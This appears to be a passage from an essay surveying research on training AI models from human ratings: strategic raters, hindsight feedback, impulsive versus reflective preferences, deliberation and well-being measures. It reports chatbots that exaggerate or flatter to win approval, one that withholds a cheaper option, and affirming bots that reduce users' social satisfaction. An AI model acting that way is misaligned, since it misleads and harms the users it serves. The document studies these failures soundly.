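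With k raters, a strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by lying, can provably deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average value to raters. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Giving everyone the second choice produces an average of 0.99. Following one rater's first choice, even if that rater is drawn by lot, produces an average of only 0.1. But if the method selected good compromises, raters could gain by misreporting their second choices.

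Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce the drawback by making further assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and takes the median weight instead of the average. If five raters give detail weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and average are both 3. If the last rater claims 50, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. A small incentive to lie remains because the method estimates the weights from noisy choices. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the limit on what a liar can gain.

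The method assumes that a model can vary each feature independently, for example by adding detail without adding length. It also assumes that the median weight is close to the average, which isn't true when a minority cares a great deal about a feature. If 80% of students give information about financial aid a weight of 0 and 20% give it a weight of 5, the average is 1 but the median is 0, however many students take part.

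Another approach, proposed by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, lets raters divide their support among several answers and imposes costs designed to make honesty each rater's best strategy. In the paper's model, this also maximises total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payment schemes are often impractical.

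Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these examples suggest. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof if people's values depend linearly on an answer's features, they hardly ever waver in their choices, and the training questions match those the model gets later. Under these conditions, the trained model serves each person as well, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed her choice. Lying would only make the model less likely to do what a rater wants, and she couldn't exaggerate, because a click doesn't record how strongly she prefers an answer.

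Real raters do waver, which gives them some room to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers warm replies might honestly pick them 73% of the time, but she could pick them every time to gain more influence. The theorem also covers only choices between two answers, so a developer who selects the highest-scoring of many answers faces the Borda count's weakness again.

Following a random rater can greatly reduce average welfare when most people slightly prefer an answer that a few strongly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this loss has no upper limit in the worst case. But in data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems, they found that the loss was only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare, as measured by people's preferences.

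All of this work models strategic rating mathematically and does not measure how often raters do it. Park and colleagues mention online reviews, where people may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. Users who organise to press the same button might have a similar motive. A paid rater has less reason to do this, since one click barely affects the model and her job may depend on agreeing with the company's own answers. She may instead misreport her preferences to match what she thinks the company wants. Developers could test for both behaviours by comparing three groups of raters. They would tell the first group that their choices will train a model, tell the second that the company will check their choices against the company's own answers, and tell the third neither.

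## Whether informed, delayed or deliberated judgments do better

An honest rater can still judge too early. The user who presses thumbs-up on the evening before her presentation doesn't yet know how the talk will go, and the woman who prefers the comforting answer about her mole hasn't seen a biopsy result. They might judge better after learning the consequences, thinking calmly or talking to other people. If developers could use those later judgments, this would partly answer Dahl's challenge, because raters would be correcting themselves, so nobody else would have to decide what is good for them.

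### Ratings after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a conversation contains a prediction. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot before her new television arrives is partly rating how good she expects the television to be. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating, so training on such ratings rewards exaggeration. If she rates the chatbot after the television arrives, she is more likely to mark it down for a false claim.

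Collecting real outcomes takes time, and causing some of them would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then predicts what happens next, and the customer gives feedback after seeing this prediction. The language model does not see the conversation, so the chatbot's claims cannot influence the predicted outcome. Even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the facts.

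Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rating can miss if it comes too soon. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and a step's value can vary by at most R. A rater who has seen N further steps can misjudge the difference between two courses of events by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 9 for an immediate rating, about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. A few days may be enough to judge a television, but judging a friendship or a tumour can take years.

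In the main experiments, a chatbot had the price and eight features of three products, and each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price the customer paid. A large language model simulated the customers and the outcomes. When the researchers trained a Llama 2 chatbot on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value to customers was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback gave lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher true value, 0.18.

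Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
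| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second row, which comes from the same people, shows a difference between the two chatbots. A developer who looked only at the first row would think they were equally good. But the researchers assigned the requirements and nobody spent any money, so the "true value" measures success at a set task. Whether a screen has 8K resolution is also unusually easy to check. People tested the finished chatbots, but a language model gave the feedback used to train them. Its preferences matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared them.

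Even in hindsight, customers also can't take into account what they never learn. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. She bought it, found that it met her requirement and had no reason to complain. By the researchers' own measure, her purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, while the cheaper model would have scored 1.

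Better information doesn't remove the effect of luck on raters' judgments. Suppose 5 in every 100 darkened moles are cancerous, and a chatbot tells 100 women with darkened moles to see a doctor. Once the results are in, 95 women know that their moles were harmless, and they may wish the chatbot had reassured them instead. If they all do, reassurance wins the vote 95 to 5. Yet if an unnecessary appointment lowers a woman's welfare by 1 point and a missed cancer lowers it by 1,000, sending everyone to a doctor loses 95 points in total and reassuring everyone loses 5,000. The votes are all well informed, but counting them equally leaves out how much more the other five women stand to lose. A developer would have to ask how much each outcome mattered, or ask the women to judge the advice by what anyone could have known at the time.

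### Impulse and reflection

People also make choices they regret even when they have all the facts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. She may love the chips, or she may hope the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills it because she ate so many could make things worse.

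They model a social media user as two selves. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value of v from each post while it remains interested, which it does with probability q after each one. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. If she visits at all, then on average:

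posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wants to read, and the second covers those she reads because she can't stop. With v at 2 and W at 1, different changes to the content have these effects:

| Content | Average posts per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original content (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
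| Content that stays interesting for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Content that is harder to stop reading (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Content that is harder still to stop reading (q = 0.8, p = 0.85) | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only how hard its content is to put down, maximising the length of visits leaves the user with a net value of zero. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, however, and then a moderate amount of it makes the user better off. A developer who judges a chatbot by how long people talk to it faces the same uncertainty.

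Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is plausible in the case of potato chips, but less obviously right for someone who says she wants documentaries but gets more out of comedies. Their model offers no way to settle her case, which resembles the conflict between night and morning choices that Bernheim and Rangel left open.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each one they collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The algorithm selected posts by predicting replies, shares and other engagement. Participants saw the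 posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent political posts. The algorithm's political posts were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted from political content. The gap in stated value is real but small, and it doesn't support the idea that people dislike most of what holds their attention.

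The researchers then reranked each person's posts, about twenty, by what that person had said they wanted. The new selection had less anger and partisanship, but most of the reduction came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Reflection apparently did not make people more eager to hear from their opponents. This part of the study was exploratory, and civil posts from opponents may have been rare among the twenty, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

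When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more posts from their own side. The improvement came from a standard the researchers added to users' stated wishes. Participants also judged each post right after reading it, and nobody measured whether the reranked selection would have made them better off.

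### Judgments after discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to observe informed preferences directly. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again. They typically know more by the end, and many change their minds. Bartels and Althaus, by contrast, had to estimate statistically what a better-informed public would think.

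Discussion can also make votes easier to combine. In a 2013 study of deliberative polls, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean found that participants' rankings tended to move closer to a single shared scale, such as from less to more public spending. The effect was clearest on issues that people had thought little about before. If everyone ranks the options by their distance from a favourite point on one scale, majority cycles cannot occur. But people who share a scale can still all be mistaken about which end of it is good for them. Participants who read the same briefing papers may also pick up the same errors, which would make their votes less independent.

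For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements but cannot reply to them, so participants deliberated little. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias than the second on a standard test and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. People found the two about equally helpful and harmless.

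Those results show that a developer can use the public's principles without making a model noticeably worse, but not that the model serves the public's interests better. The method also moves the problem of pooling to an earlier stage. As Halpern and colleagues observe, somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, is designed more directly to produce agreement. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

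Less division is valuable if people have to live under a common rule, but it is weak evidence about their interests, because the system does not check facts and a group can agree on something false. Five friends of the wedding guest, for example, could all endorse a statement that she owes nobody an apology. Of the three methods, deliberative polling has the best claim to improve people's judgment, since it gives them information they lacked. But organisers usually measure knowledge and opinion, and rarely check later whether the participants' considered views served them well.

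### Measuring how people fare

Some recent studies measure how people's lives are going separately from their approval. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the affirming chatbot kept rating it as helpful even though they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives. They also felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They had three weeks to revise their first impression and did not. A developer who collected only ratings would have missed their lower social satisfaction.

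Longer experience did change opinions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their early lead in engagingness. First-day ratings therefore overstated how much people would enjoy those versions a month later. People also found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones at first, but there was no clear difference when ratings were averaged over the month. Even a month of ratings could not have replaced the separate health measures, which showed no discernible benefit.

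Approval and well-being can also rise together. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup reported a lasting reduction in distress. They were also more willing to recommend the experience than a control group (7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80). Because the control group only answered surveys, the trial suggests that people can tell something helpful from very little help, which is easier than telling a helpful chatbot from a merely pleasant one.

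*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports some improvements in students' mood and loneliness from a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot. The researchers distinguished between raising well-being and preventing its decline. This distinction matters when relying on users' own later judgments. A student who feels worse at the end of a hard term may conclude that the app did nothing for her, even though she would have felt worse still without it. She can't observe how the term would have gone without the app, but a control group gives a reasonable estimate.

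Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study adjusted for dropout, but users chose how much they used the service, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to the characters for company.

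None of these studies compares training on immediate approval with training on later well-being in ordinary use. They show that researchers can measure well-being and that approval sometimes fails to predict it. It is still unknown how often the two diverge across everyday requests, most of which have little to do with loneliness or heartbreak.

### Who may say that a rating was mistaken

If a developer decides that the woman with the mole was wrong to prefer the comforting answer and discounts her click, an anti-paternalist will ask what entitles the company to do that. Developers want revenue and fear lawsuits, so they have reasons to call a rating mistaken when it is only inconvenient. To limit its liability, a company could dismiss every thumbs-down on a long disclaimer as impatience. Such errors would also be hard to detect, because users can't complain about losing an answer they would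 have chosen but never saw. By contrast, when OpenAI followed users' ratings too closely in April 2025, the resulting flattery was visible, and users' reactions helped to expose it within days.

Even a well-meaning developer can make things worse by overruling users. If a user picks the better of two answers for her 80% of the time and the developer, judging independently, picks it 70% of the time, they disagree in 38% of cases. She is right in 24 of those 38, so overruling her whenever they disagree makes things worse 63% of the time. On a medical question, where she might be right 40% of the time and the developer 90%, overruling her would be correct in 93% of disagreements. The case for intervening therefore has to be made subject by subject, and general expertise doesn't justify a developer in overriding users' preferences about humor.

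The reply to the anti-paternalist is that a developer who trains on approval is also making a decision on users' behalf. Asking for a rating straight after the answer puts the woman's judgment when she is frightened at night ahead of her judgment in the morning. The developer also chooses the question, the raters and the counting rule. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model never overrules users, yet they can gain nothing from the time they spend on it.

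Ordinary use shows some sign of the same tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for patterns that could weaken people's control over their own lives, such as confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting her or writing her personal messages for her in full. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But conversations with more potential to weaken users' control received higher approval ratings, so training on approval alone could make such patterns more common. The analysis measured the potential for harm and did not establish that any users were harmed.

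The reply shows that following approval isn't neutral, but not that developers may substitute any standard they like. Outsiders can check whether a company follows users' ratings, but a company that claims to know users' real interests can excuse almost anything unless it says in advance what would prove the claim wrong. A user's rating also helps decide what other people will read when they ask about their moles. A developer who discounts it reduces her influence over strangers but leaves her free to ignore the advice she gets. That is less intrusive than forcing her to see a doctor, though it is still an intrusion if the chatbot will no longer give her an answer she has good reason to want.

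Letting people's own later judgments correct their earlier ones avoids much of this dispute. The shoppers who returned their televisions applied the same requirement as before after learning one more fact, and they didn't need a developer to tell them what they wanted. When people's aims stay the same and the outcome becomes clear, there is a strong case for replacing their first rating with their second.

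The claim weakens when the system has influenced the second rating too. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that how competent, useful and close an AI adviser seemed changed mostly with repeated use, whether or not the adviser had personal information about the user. Milli and colleagues note a slower version of the problem. People tend to follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the timeline they seem to have chosen for themselves. If the wedding guest talks to an affirming chatbot for a year, she may lose her friend and sincerely say that she is better off. Her rating would look the same whether her approval came from wisdom or from the chatbot's influence.

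Liang and colleagues prevent this kind of influence on their simulated outcomes by hiding the conversation from the model that predicts them. A developer can't hide a conversation from the person who had it, but can look for evidence that the chatbot could have affected only by changing what happened, such as whether the woman saw a doctor or whether the guest and her friend still speak. Comparing these results between people randomly assigned to different chatbots would show what each chatbot caused, although somebody would still have to decide which results are good.

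Later ratings also leave out people who have stopped using the chatbot or died. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice, 70 benefit and 30 suffer, and 20 of those who suffer stop using it. If only those who benefited approve, the approval rate is 88% among the 80 who remain, but it would be 70% among all 100. The woman whose cancer went untreated may not be alive to answer a survey. A developer who wants later judgments to correct earlier ones must therefore follow up everyone who received the advice, including those who left.

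Users could also say beforehand how they want a chatbot to treat them when they are upset. If the woman with the mole said in the spring that she would always want to hear about a possible cancer, and says so again after her treatment, a developer can discount the click she made in between based on her own values alone. This doesn't work for the wedding guest if she asks for candour at the start but sincerely prefers affirmation a year later.
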